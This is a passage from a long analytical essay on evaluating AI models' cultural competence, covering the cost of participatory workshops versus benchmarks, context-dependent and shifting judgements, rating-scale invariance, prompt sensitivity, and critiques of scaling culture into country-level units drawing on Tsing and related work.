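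Pay was also only part of what the project needed. The workers found writing questions difficult at first, and coordinators gave them training sessions, examples and individual tutoring. The 780 adapted questions were not used in the evaluation because many made little sense outside the conversations they came from. The five health charities worked for nothing, which is part of the reason Samiksha looks cheap. They had time for a few hour-long conversations but not for writing model answers or applying detailed scoring rules. The researchers plan to pay them if the project grows.

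Hamna and colleagues are turning what they learned into training materials and an online system for writing and checking questions. These might lower $c$ for the next language, but they have not yet shown by how much.

### What large benchmarks cost now

Tests that ask fixed questions can be very cheap to run. *OenoBench* (2026), a set of 3,266 questions about wine, cost one cent to run on a small open model and $10.54 on DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before answering. The whole project spent $783 on models, and the final run of 16 configurations took about two hours. *PluraMath* (2026) has 500 mathematics problems in each of 22 languages, and its budget for running the models was $961.84. Because the answer to a mathematics problem is the same in every language, *PluraMath* did not need to gather separate answers for each one, a step that took 658 people for BLEnD.

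Benchmarks that rely on experts cost far more to build. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's GDPval, a test of work tasks from 44 occupations, cost at least $566,296 in workers' time. The calculation assumes 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews per task and 109 minutes per review, which comes to about 12,000 hours. The estimate is rough, made with only low to medium confidence. The worked example takes fewer hours (7,200) and slightly less money in participants' pay, but it needs those hours every year, whereas GDPval's makers paid for theirs once.

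The assumption that $m$ is small has also become less safe. Many newer tests give a model a long task to do by itself, such as repairing software, which may take hundreds of steps. *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes that running SWE-bench Verified, a test of this kind, costs thousands of dollars on some models, which shuts out small academic groups. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, at $2,829 on a leading model. Paying 12 people for a four-hour workshop at STELA's rate would cost $3,600, which is not much more.

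The same article reports that Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. The Princeton team has since paused adding new models. Some benchmark makers cut the cost of human judging by using a model instead. *VLURes* (2025) used a model to score 1.28 million outputs for about $1,191.

### The sum and the repetition

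A university department would struggle to pay the total cost, but it would also struggle to pay for the newest automated tests. A large AI company could pay much more easily. If OpenAI could pay for 12,000 hours of expert work on one benchmark, a company like it could pay for 2,400 hours of discussion in 50 communities, even if staff time doubled or tripled the bill.

The need to repeat such a study is harder to deal with. STELA recruited and held discussions with four groups, in one country and one language, from November 2022 to March 2023. A company that releases three models a year leaves about four months between them, so a study of that length would still be under way when the next model came out. More money would let the organisers work in many places at once, but each place would still need a partner who knows it and people willing to come back. Participants may lose patience before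 the money runs out, particularly if they see no change in the models.

The case for thick evaluation does not require a full workshop for every release, though. Repeating the study in every community every time is the most expensive way to organise it, and $R$ is the easiest part of the formula to reduce. $K$ is harder to reduce, because skipping a community means having no judgement from the people in it.

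## Why is a cultural judgement hard to generalise?

Money can pay for more workshops, but people in different places would still judge the same picture differently, and often for good reasons.

### A score that depends on who is looking

A participant from Kashmir in the Indian workshops told Qadri and colleagues that people in the West try to make images more diverse by including Muslims. Most people in Kashmir are Muslim, so such images showed her only the local majority. She said that what counts as diversity elsewhere "might actually be monotony in my area". She also wanted to see Muslims without hijabs and women who are not Muslim.

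The right judgement here depends on the output $x$ and also on a context $c$, which covers where the judge lives, when, and what the picture is for. (In this section $c$ means context, not cost.) Let $a(x,c)$ be 1 if picture $x$ is acceptable in context $c$ and 0 if it is not. A benchmark with one label per item leaves out $c$ altogether. If the organisers ask many people and pool their answers, the score for $n$ pictures is

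$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} w_c\, a(x_i, c)$$

where $w_c$ is the share of raters who judge from context $c$. The inner sum is an average over contexts, so two models can have the same $S$ and very different scores in every context.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Raters judge whether a generator's pictures of Indian women are suitably diverse. Group A, 90% of the raters, live where Muslims are a minority. Group B, the other 10%, live in Kashmir. The developer then updates the generator so that more of the women wear hijabs.

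| Approval | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% of raters) | 80% | 84% |
| Group B (10% of raters) | 20% | 5% |
| Pooled score | 74% | 76.1% |
| Average with both groups weighted equally | 50% | 44.5% |

The pooled score after the update is 0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 5 = 76.1, so the developer sees an improvement, although group B now rejects 19 pictures out of 20. The pooled score would have risen however group B responded, because group A's four extra points add 3.6 to it, while group B had only 20 points to lose, which are worth 2. More raters would make the 76.1% more precise, but the pooled score would still show an improvement.

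If 90% of the users resemble group A, the pooled score is a fair estimate of how many users will approve. If the groups are weighted equally, however, the update looks like a mistake. Choosing the weights means deciding how much each group's view should count, and no amount of data can settle that.

### Scores by group and models of disagreement

The simplest fix is to report each group's score separately. A developer who sees 84% next to 5% will notice the problem, and this takes little extra work if the organisers recorded who the raters were. Each group's score can also generalise to new pictures in the ordinary statistical sense. A judgement that depends on context can therefore still generalise if the evaluator knows the context.

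Choosing the groups is harder. Countries are the usual choice, but they can hide as much variation as a pooled score does. *Culture is Everywhere* gives the example of ChatGPT's tendency to discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, a mostly American position, though many Americans put public safety first. One person's judgement can also depend on context. A participant in India said she would wear the clothes in one picture in her village but not in the city.

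Some researchers model individual annotators instead. According to work reviewed in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), models trained to predict people's labels improve mainly by learning the habits of particular annotators, and much less by learning demographic patterns. Demographic groups therefore seem to capture only part of $c$.

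*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It measures how strongly each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions, then finds the single factor that best explains the pattern. A respondent's "competence" is how closely they follow that factor, and the consensus answer is an average weighted by competence. The larger the share of variation the factor explains, the stronger the consensus.

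They applied this to World Values Survey answers from ten countries and to the answers of ten models prompted to respond for those countries. On questions about corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one 80% of the time in ethnically mixed countries and 88% in less mixed ones. But the models agreed with one another more than people did, which a comparison of average answers would have missed.

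The method measures competence as agreement with the majority pattern, as Pothugunta and Lalor point out. Fitting groups A and B together would probably give the Kashmiri raters low competence scores and therefore little weight, which is the same problem as before. Fitting each group separately avoids this, but somebody still has to choose the groups.

### Does a rating mean the same thing everywhere?

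Comparing groups also requires that the question measures the same thing in each of them. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. If $\eta$ is a person's actual opinion, $Y$ the rating they give and $g$ their group, it requires

$$P(Y \mid \eta, g) = P(Y \mid \eta)$$

Two people who like a picture equally should be equally likely to give it four out of five, wherever they live. Otherwise, part of the gap between two groups' ratings may come from how they use the scale.

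There is a good deal of evidence that people use scales differently. *Culture is Everywhere* cites research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. People who endorsed individualism used the midpoint less, even on questions that had nothing to do with culture.

Researchers can try to correct for differences in how generously or boldly people rate. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) collected 36 ratings from 1 to 5 from each participant, then measured each person's average rating and the share of their ratings that were 1 or 5. It rescaled every rating by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This removes the differences in rating style, but it also removes any real difference in overall approval. If Kashmiri raters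 dislike nearly all the pictures, the correction would hide the main thing the evaluation was supposed to find.

A more careful approach is to check each question for invariance, meaning that it works the same way across groups. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), a study of people's willingness to let AI agents act for them in online dating, found that two of seven questions worked differently across language groups. Letting those two vary between groups while holding the other five fixed hardly changed the main results. The paper suggests that accepting contact from someone else's agent involves norms about politeness and authenticity, which differ between cultures, and advises repeating the check in every market. The approach needs several questions that work the same way everywhere, so it can't be applied to an evaluation that asks only whether a picture is coherent.

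A clear difference between groups can still be hard to explain. When researchers translated a questionnaire about how empathetic a technology seems into Chinese, the English and Chinese groups rated the empathic examples similarly but the unempathic ones differently. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) argues that a bad translation would have shifted all the ratings. A reluctance to give very low scores could explain the difference, but so could the researchers' use of different channels to recruit the two groups.

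Sometimes the test question is unclear. NormAd-ETI is a benchmark of 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. A model has to say whether the action in each story is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. The fullest version of the prompt includes a specific rule of etiquette, and the barest gives only the name of a country. "Neither" is correct when the benchmark pairs the story with a rule from an unrelated culture, so the rule doesn't apply, but the prompt doesn't explain that "neither" has this meaning.

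Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that the average accuracy of seven models fell from 78% with the rule to 55% with only the country name. They then scored two judgements separately, whether the rule applied and whether the action followed it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the country name, the models scored 0.53 on whether the action followed the rule and 0.05 on whether the rule applied. Even the two strongest models scored only 0.15 and 0.11 on whether the rule applied, because nobody can tell that without seeing the rule. A country name was a poor substitute for the context, and the single accuracy figure did not show which judgement had failed.

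### Do cultural scores survive a change of wording?

Models' answers also depend on the form of a question. Many researchers study "cultural alignment" by giving a model a values survey and comparing its answers with those of people in different countries. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time and changed only the layout, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey.

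Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o showed preferences between countries. When a neutral option was added, it chose that option in every comparison. They also found that knowing where a country stands on one or two cultural dimensions barely helps predict how it groups with other countries overall. This was true of the human data as well as the models' answers, so it counts against narrow tests of culture in general.

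Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the noise. They gave twelve models ten survey questions, in 30 wordings and three tones of voice, and computed for each model $m$ and question $q$

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of the answers across repeats of the same prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences between models, as it was in 49 of 117 cases (42%). A change of tone moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries.

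This ratio is a harsh test because it adds the two kinds of noise together, although independent errors partly cancel, and because it concerns a single answer, when an evaluator could average over 30 wordings. Broad findings held up better. All ten models that answered enough questions to have a position on the map landed in the half associated with self-expression, as Western-made models had in earlier work. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which studies whether a model's political neutrality depends on the language of the prompt, also found that broad patterns were more reproducible than individual results. The overall pattern across languages and topics reproduced with a correlation of 0.967, but results for a single model on a single topic in a single language reproduced at only 0.398.

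Other recent results are more encouraging. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies about moral stories from eight newer models in six languages. Different ways of asking mostly gave the same judgements, with median correlations of at least 0.90. The exception was the yes or no that opened a reply to a negative question such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?". A Japanese speaker who answers *hai* ("yes") to a neutral negative question is confirming the negative, while an English "yes" can confirm or contradict it. Verdicts read from the first word correlated at only 0.67 with verdicts read from the whole sentence in the same replies. Reading the whole sentence fixed the problem because the models' judgements had stayed much the same.

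Wang found that when two small models answered European survey questions as people from 30 countries, scales that gave only numbers led them to rank the countries backwards on some questions. Naming the two ends of the scale in words stopped this. The effect of wording also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' descriptions of their own values changed moderately with the wording, but their decisions in concrete scenarios were highly stable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that, under several alternative wordings and response scales, models understate the differences between societies.

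Good design can therefore remove much of this instability. But all these studies are about how models answer surveys, and a stable answer may still measure the wrong thing. Nguyen and Ahmad call stability a precondition for validity, not a substitute for it.

### The portability trap

The Kashmiri case is also an example of what Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), writing about fairness in machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call the portability trap: failing to see that a solution designed for one social context may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn to value code they can reuse anywhere, and machine learning encourages such reuse by sorting problems by type of task. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an applicant will be a bad employee is a yes-or-no prediction in each case, so the same software, with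 the same built-in definition of fairness, seems to suit all three.

A mistake has very different consequences in hiring and in court, though. An employer who wrongly invites someone to an interview loses a little time, while a court that wrongly labels a defendant high-risk may keep them locked up. Selbst and colleagues add that a system may not transfer well even between two courts, because their concerns about fairness can differ so much.

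They compare this with the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich's study of light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project in West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had thought about different electrical sockets but not about how villagers would share a generator, or how anyone would meter and pay for the electricity.

Transfer learning and domain adaptation are methods for moving a machine learning model from one setting to another. Selbst and colleagues object that these methods represent a change of context only as a change in the statistical distribution of features and labels. That can be enough when the developer knows that the meaning of a label has changed. If "diverse" calls for different pictures in Kashmir than in Delhi, the developer can collect new labels in Kashmir and retrain, which amounts to scoring by group. But a developer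 may not know that the meaning has changed, and a high score in the original setting gives them no reason to check.

Later work has mostly confirmed that cultural judgements are hard to generalise, but has not found a general solution. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) cites evidence that practitioners struggled to adapt ready-made fairness toolkits to their own systems. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022) warns that general-purpose models make it more tempting to do without experts in each subject. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a procedure for choosing a fairness metric to suit the context. This is a sensible compromise because the same procedure can lead to different choices in different contexts. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may be too prescriptive for some cases and that the literature it draws on is mostly Western.

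### When the answer itself changes

Cultural judgements change over time, but scores by group and careful scales both assume that they are settled. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of the right answers to a cultural benchmark change every year. After five years, a model that had kept up perfectly would get $0.95^5 \approx 77\%$ on the original answers, while a model that had learned the old answers would get 100%. Nguyen and Ahmad similarly warn that their map describes people as they were when they were surveyed.

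The organisers can pay to ask again, but the effect of discussion is harder to deal with. Talking about one image can change how people judge the next, and the workshop participants formed some of their goals only as they talked. The judgement then depends on the picture, the context and the earlier conversation. The statistical guarantees behind benchmarks assume an unchanging source, so they do not cover a group that learns from each picture.

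An evaluator could still ask fifty separate groups to discuss the same pictures and measure the share that ended up objecting. That share would be a good statistic, and it might well predict what the next fifty groups would do. It would not give a single correct answer for each picture, because reasonable groups might end up with different views of what the picture is for. It is also unclear how much people shape one another's judgements, because Qadri and colleagues describe this influence but do not count how many people changed their minds.

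*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) goes much further, claiming that predicting complex human behaviour precisely is impossible in principle. That may be true of individuals, but evaluations usually need only aggregates, which can be very regular. When Wang split the respondents to the European survey into two random halves, the countries' averages in one half correlated at 0.98 with those in the other. This shows that the averages are stable at one moment and with fixed questions, conditions that discussion disturbs.

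Qualitative researchers answer this problem with transferability, which leaves readers to judge whether a finding applies elsewhere. A reader who learns what the Kashmiri participant objected to, and why, can ask whether a generator shows only the local majority in another region. The 5% approval rate in the invented example would not transfer, but the objection might. This approach relies on readers who know the new place well enough to judge whether it is similar, and it gives little help to a developer who has to choose quickly between two models.

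Hidden groups and mismatched scales are faults in particular tests, and evaluators already have ways to find and reduce them. The dependence of cultural judgements on discussion and purpose is the only difficulty in this section that conflicts with generalisation itself, and it conflicts only with the kind in which a stored answer is supposed to hold for everyone.

### Do the critics' own findings generalise?

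Although Qadri and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise, *JuICE* has already used the five dimensions outside South Asia. If the dimensions keep working, the critics will have produced a general finding about how people judge pictures and stories of their own culture.

The same questions can be useful across cultures even when the answers differ. "Is anything missing that you would expect to see?" makes sense in both Colombo and Zurich, though a Sri Lankan may say beaches and a Swiss person something else. Similarly, the claim that the right answer depends on context can be true in every context without contradicting itself. The idea of the portability trap also applies in more than one setting, since Selbst and colleagues use it for both courts and hiring.

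However, if the questions can be the same everywhere, an organisation could ask them in hundreds of places with one common procedure, which would leave the critics with an argument only against a common answer key. They would also have to submit the five dimensions to the checks that other questionnaires face, because "coherent" might not mean the same thing to raters in Lahore and Seoul. *Culture is Everywhere* takes an intermediate position. It proposes adding tests of cultural failures to existing general benchmarks, but suggests that hate speech, which annotators from five English-speaking countries could not agree on, may need a separate metric for each culture.

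## Can culture be divided into units that scale?

Asking the same questions in hundreds of places works only if other parts of the procedure, such as the groups people belong to and the form in which they answer, also stay the same everywhere. The anthropologist Anna Tsing has studied how people make parts like these. In *On Nonscalability*, Tsing (2012) argues that knowledge and things do not naturally exist in neatly nested sizes, and that it takes hard work to make them fit that pattern. Tsing observes that people come to think otherwise because computers zoom across magnifications so easily.

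### Sugar cane and mushrooms

In *The Mushroom at the End of the World*, Tsing (2015) describes scalability as growth without a change of framework. For example, a scalable business keeps the same organisation as it expands, and a scalable research project accepts only data that already fit its framework.

This kind of growth needs identical units that do not affect one another or the project. Adding pixels to an image, for example, does not change what a pixel is. In *Another Scalability is Possible! From Nonscalability to Cosmolocal Scalability*, Kostakis, Lemos and Kouvara (2024) list pixels, cloned sugar cane and standardised labour among the essay's examples.

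The Portuguese set up sugarcane plantations in Brazil in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. They exterminated the local people and plants, treated the land as empty, and brought in a crop and workers from elsewhere. The cane grew from cuttings stuck in the ground, so every plant was a clone, and in the New World it had few relationships with other species. The workers were enslaved Africans, who had no local ties and therefore no established escape routes, and they had to cut cane at the pace of the mill. With plants and workers like these, planters could repeat the same plantation across the warm parts of the world. The profits were high partly because nobody counted extermination and slavery as costs.

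Tsing contrasts the cane with matsutake, a wild mushroom that sells for high prices in Japan. The fungus takes carbohydrates from the roots of its host trees and in return helps them grow in poor soil. Japanese research institutions had spent millions of yen trying to cultivate it, but had not succeeded when Tsing wrote. A grower can't isolate the fungus from the tree, because the fungus depends on their relationship to live. Such relationships change a project as it grows, so a scalable project has to keep them out. Tsing writes that scalability "banishes meaningful diversity, that is, diversity that might change things".

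However, Tsing thinks it would be "a huge mistake" to assume that scalability is bad and nonscalability good. Unregulated loggers, for example, destroy forests faster than scientific foresters do.

The two kinds of project also depend on each other. In the 1960s and 1970s, foresters in the American Pacific Northwest tried to run forests much like plantations, with trees of one species and one age, by poisoning other species and keeping out fire. But the valuable ponderosa pines need periodic fires to reproduce, so firs and lodgepole pines grew instead, and the timber companies eventually left. Matsutake do well under lodgepole pines that have gone forty or fifty years without burning, so Oregon's mushroom trade exists partly because a scalable project failed.

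Scalable projects also use nonscalable ones. Wal-Mart tracks every product by its barcode, so it can expand smoothly while its suppliers make the goods in different ways, some of which may involve theft or violence. Similarly, a model's leaderboard score puts many people's judgements into one format, and it doesn't show who those people were or how they worked.

### Scale thinking

Tsing was writing mostly about land and trade. Hanna and Park (2020), in *Against Scale*, apply the idea to Silicon Valley. They use "scale thinking" for a worldview in which efficient growth decides which problems and solutions are worth pursuing. It has three tenets: (1) scalability is morally good, because a scalable system serves more people with less waste; (2) designing such a system requires quantitative methods; and (3) it requires finding a few core, measurable elements that can stay the same as the system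 grows. They illustrate this with a quote from the investor Paul Graham, who wrote that a barbershop doesn't scale.

They argue that this way of thinking requires interchangeable parts and users who are all much the same. Their example of interchangeable parts is software "containers", standard packages of code that run on any machine. On users, they retell a story from the media scholar Safiya Noble about Kandis, who owned a salon with mostly Black customers in a mostly white college town. Kandis had to work hard to get the salon listed on Yelp, a review site, and customers hesitated to "check in" there because they already felt over-watched. A system that measures a business by its check-ins will underestimate such a salon's popularity, and collecting more check-ins from everyone else won't correct this.

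Their alternative is mutual aid, in which people in a community meet one another's needs. During the 2020 pandemic, volunteers for Bed-Stuy Strong, a network in Brooklyn, wrote software to help neighbours get food and money to each other. They said they were not looking for a system that scales, and they expected people to switch between giving and receiving help. The developers still sorted people into categories, such as being elderly, having a weak immune system or living with children, but they chose categories that showed volunteers what kind of help each person needed.

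*Against Scale* is a short, programmatic essay that does not compare how many people such a network feeds with how many a larger, more uniform scheme would. One of its own examples also counts against its argument. The Black Panther Party's free breakfasts for children were local mutual aid, but Hanna and Park describe them as a model that the federal government could use for a national school breakfast programme. This suggests that a local relationship can sometimes be copied very widely, at least in part.

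### The country as a unit

Cultural benchmarks usually grow by adding questions, languages and places, without changing how they divide people up and score them. *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 benchmarks that test how well language models fit different cultures, leaving out any that used images or video. Two of the researchers labelled each benchmark separately, and a third settled disagreements that remained after discussion.

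They found that 80 of the 105 benchmarks define culture by region, usually a country or group of countries, and 61 by language. Only 13 consider gender, 12 social class, 9 age, 8 religion and 7 ethnicity. The paper gives region's share as 37.9%, but this is a share of all 211 labels, and a benchmark can have several. Region is used in 76% of the benchmarks.

A test of Singaporean food that looks only for the most widespread habits will miss Malay and Indian cooking, and who needs halal or vegetarian meals. A more serious example comes from 2025, when Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the organisation Humane Intelligence had 362 experts examine four language models across nine Asian countries. The experts identified 3,222 instances of cultural bias. One model stereotyped Singapore's Chinatown and Little India as having more crime, supposedly because immigrants there mix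 little with other people. Only six of the 105 benchmarks cover Singapore, and none of the six tests for stereotypes or considers gender, class or ethnicity.

The obvious remedy, using smaller units, requires far more data. Suppose BLEnD, which collected answers from five people in each of 16 places, had also divided each place by four religions, three age groups, two genders and three social classes. It would have had 16 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,152 groups. At five people per group and 500 questions per person, it would have needed 2.88 million answers instead of 40,000. Statisticians can avoid filling every group by estimating the separate effects of religion, age and so on and adding them up. But this assumes that being a young Malay woman in Singapore is roughly the sum of being young, Malay, female and Singaporean, which people who write about overlapping identities usually dispute.

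### The question with one answer

Wu and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by how they score answers. They classed 102 of the 105 as majority-focused, meaning that these benchmarks compare the model with the most typical view in a culture, usually by counting correct answers. Diversity-aware benchmarks also take account of minority views, usually by comparing the whole spread of answers.

They illustrate the difference with a clock manufacturer that wants to sell in Taiwan, where the phrase for giving someone a clock sounds like the phrase for sending them off to their death, so clocks make bad presents. The majority-focused answer is to avoid any association with gifts. The diversity-aware answer includes the taboo too, along with the fact that some groups of customers care about it more than others.

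The choice of scoring rule can change the result completely. Suppose that 60% of people in a country agree with a statement and 40% disagree. If the benchmark treats the majority view as correct, a model that always agrees gets full marks. A diversity-aware benchmark might instead compare the people's answers, $P$, with the model's answers over many attempts, $Q$, by the Jensen–Shannon distance:

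$$d(P,Q) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \log_2 \frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \log_2 \frac{Q_k}{M_k}}\,, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

Here $k$ runs over the possible answers, and a term counts as 0 if the $P_k$ or $Q_k$ in front of its logarithm is 0. The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 when they have no answer in common. For the model that always agrees, $P = (0.6, 0.4)$, $Q = (1, 0)$ and $M = (0.8, 0.2)$, which gives a distance of about 0.49.

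Wu and colleagues say that some of the 102 majority-focused benchmarks considered several annotators' views when collecting their data. BLEnD is one of the 102, and five people answered each of its questions in each place. But the three diversity-aware benchmarks (GlobalOpinionQA, WorldValuesBench and KorNAT) are all about values. None of the 19 benchmarks that cover food and drink is diversity-aware, though people in one country also disagree about food.

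The three exceptions show that large, repeatable tests can keep disagreement in the score. Comparing distributions therefore answers one of the critics' complaints. But the distributions record only how many people disagree, not who they are or why, and a model could match the 60–40 split by answering at random in those proportions.

### The survey item and the single word

Many tests of values take their questions from surveys, where each item has a fixed wording and a short list of answers. This format leaves out the circumstances that would change a person's answer. The participant in the Indian workshops who would wear certain clothes in the village but not in the city could express only half of that opinion by ticking "appropriate" or "inappropriate".

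AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, studied a small set of benchmarks more closely and distinguished four views of culture. Culture as knowledge consists of facts, such as which foods and holidays belong to a place. Culture as preference is a set of shared attitudes, and most tests that use survey items take this view. Culture as dynamics is something people do together in particular situations, so the meaning depends on who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. Culture as bias shows up in stereotypes. Most of the benchmarks rely on the first two views, but the researchers consider the third closest to how anthropologists now think.

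They also looked for six faults. The paper describes 20 benchmarks, but its table of faults has 21 rows.

| Fault | Benchmarks with the fault, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Relies on online sources whose users are mostly Western, male and urban | 20 |
| Treats a few annotators as representing a whole culture | 16 |
| Reduces moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers | 7 |
| Treats a country as a culture | 6 |
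| Assumes that people in a culture agree | 6 |
| Removes the context | 4 |

These counts are rough. The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand, and their table doesn't always match their text. For instance, they criticise BBQ, a test of stereotypes, for asking questions without social history, but don't mark it in the table as lacking context. NormAd, the test of etiquette in 75 countries, isn't marked as treating countries as cultures. Country also matters less here than in the larger review, partly because several of these benchmarks are about stereotypes of race or gender.

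AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute all six faults to the field's drive for scalability and numbers, which is more convincing for some faults than for others. The two most common faults concern who answered the questions, and a benchmark could reduce both by scaling up and recruiting more people from more places. Assuming agreement and removing context, however, are faults in how the benchmark defines an item. If each item allows one answer and has no setting, adding more items will not fix either fault.

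The smallest unit is a single word. The essay on maps and territories in Communications of the ACM describes how social media platforms have censored the Arabic word *shaheed* as harmful. It is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers use it for many kinds of death, including death from illness. As with the flagging of "queer", a list of labelled words can't separate one use from another, however long it is. The platform would need a larger unit, such as the whole post together with its author and the person it describes, and reviewers who know how Arabic speakers use the word. The essay shows how this kind of error happens but not how common it is, because it gives no figures for how many harmless posts the platforms removed.

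A different proposed unit is an object with several accounts attached. An Akan drum in a dataset might have one label about forced migration and the slave trade and another about its place in everyday Akan life today. Such a dataset could grow to thousands of objects without further redesign, but somebody would have to decide whose accounts to include.

### How far does the plantation comparison go?

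The planters changed the world to fit their units, whereas benchmark makers mostly describe it badly. Malay families in Singapore keep cooking the same food whatever a benchmark leaves out. The description can lead to harm when somebody acts on it, as the platforms did with *shaheed*, or when developers use benchmark scores to choose and train models. Wu and colleagues warn that models could become increasingly tuned to majority views in this way, but they do not measure whether this happens. Nothing in a benchmark compares with slavery or extermination, and the analogy works better when limited to how uniform units make growth possible.

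The comparison fits best, unexpectedly, with the way annotators work. BLEnD collected each person's answers individually, and treating the answers as independent makes them easy to count and average. But in the South Asian workshops, people's judgements changed as they talked. In Tsing's terms, only the annotators are self-contained units. An organiser can add annotators without changing the others' answers, whereas adding a person to a workshop may change what everyone else says.

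Failure is also harder to see in a benchmark than in a forest. Anyone could see the wrong trees growing when the foresters' plan failed, but a benchmark with bad units still produces a score for every model, and those scores look the same as scores from a sound benchmark. Finding the failure takes a separate comparison with what people in the culture think, like the one in which disability organisations' ratings barely matched the automatic scores.

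The answer also depends on what counts as the framework. A fixed list of questions may have to change from place to place, but "invite people from here, show them the pictures and let them talk" could stay the same everywhere. Kostakis and colleagues describe something similar in farming, which they call "scaling wide". Farm Hack in the United States and L'Atelier Paysan in France publish designs for farm tools, and Tzoumakers, a rural workshop in Greece that two of the researchers take part in, adapts them to local needs and shares the results. The researchers admit that most contributors to open designs like these are white men from Europe and North America, and that volunteers burn out.

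Scaling wide makes it harder to compare places. If every community changes the procedure, nobody can say whether a model did better in Greece than in France.

### The case for thin description

Every comparison needs a unit, including those made by critics of scale. Qadri and colleagues recruited people by country and sorted what they said into five dimensions. Tsing compares the mushroom and timber trades by annual commercial value, which measures two very different ways of living off a forest in dollars. Tsing doesn't object to numbers as such, and writes that knowing a landscape takes "noticing as well as counting".

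John Jackson defends thin description as a necessary starting point. If he is right, a rough count of a model's errors in 75 countries can show where to hold a workshop. Annelise Riles finds thin description useful for things spread over many places, which includes AI models, since people in Colombo and Zurich use the same one. A researcher who spent a year in one city could learn a great deal about how people there see the model's pictures, but would not find out that its pictures of another continent are worse.

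Critics of benchmarks accept much of this. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that surveys allow large-scale comparison of populations and models but lose nuance, and that the nation can still be a useful category as one layer among several, for example where regulations differ. Wu and colleagues describe the majority view as clear, standard guidance that is essential for basic cultural compliance. A company that wants to avoid offending most Taiwanese customers needs to know about the taboo on giving clocks before it needs to know which customers don't mind.

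The essay on maps ends with a Lewis Carroll character who is delighted with a map on the scale of a mile to the mile, which would cover the whole country if unrolled. The essay uses the story to criticise the endless pursuit of more data. The story works just as well as a defence of thin description, since a map is useful only because it leaves most things out. The mapmaker has to know what the traveller needs and what the map has lost.

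### What "resists" could mean

People who say that culture resists being divided into units could mean that dividing it is impossible, too expensive, or harmful.

The benchmarks don't show that dividing culture into units that scale is impossible. People have divided culture into units many times, and when a unit left out something important, such as disagreement about values, some researchers found a better one. A test doesn't have to capture everything that a culture means to the people in it, which perhaps no set of units could do.

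The claim about cost is better supported. Smaller groups, larger units and several accounts per item take more people and time, and the figure of 2.88 million answers suggests how quickly the work grows. But not every question needs every possible group. A test about funerals would have to separate religions, while one about school uniforms might not.

The claim about harm depends on how people use the results. In the case of *shaheed*, they removed posts, so a bad unit harmed people fairly directly. For most of the 105 benchmarks, nobody has traced how developers' reliance on the score affected users.

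The two reviews support a narrower claim. Up to 2025, most text benchmarks of culture divided people by country or language and scored models against a typical answer, which hides disagreements that more items of the same kind would not reveal. Neither review tested whether better units would change how the models rank. Also, 74 of the 105 benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so few of their makers had had time to try a second design. There would be stronger evidence that culture cannot be divided into units if a team with enough money redrew its units with the people concerned and those people still rejected the scores.

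## Do machine learning researchers prize generalisation and scale over context?

Most cultural benchmarks divide people by country or language and score models against one typical answer. Qadri and colleagues would attribute this to the values of computing, which they argue rewards generalisation and scale. There is good evidence that machine learning researchers praise generalisation in their papers. The evidence that they prize scale is less direct, and few studies examine how they weigh either against context.

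### One hundred influential papers

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property that the writers presented as desirable. They call such a property a value, as speed is a value in an antelope.

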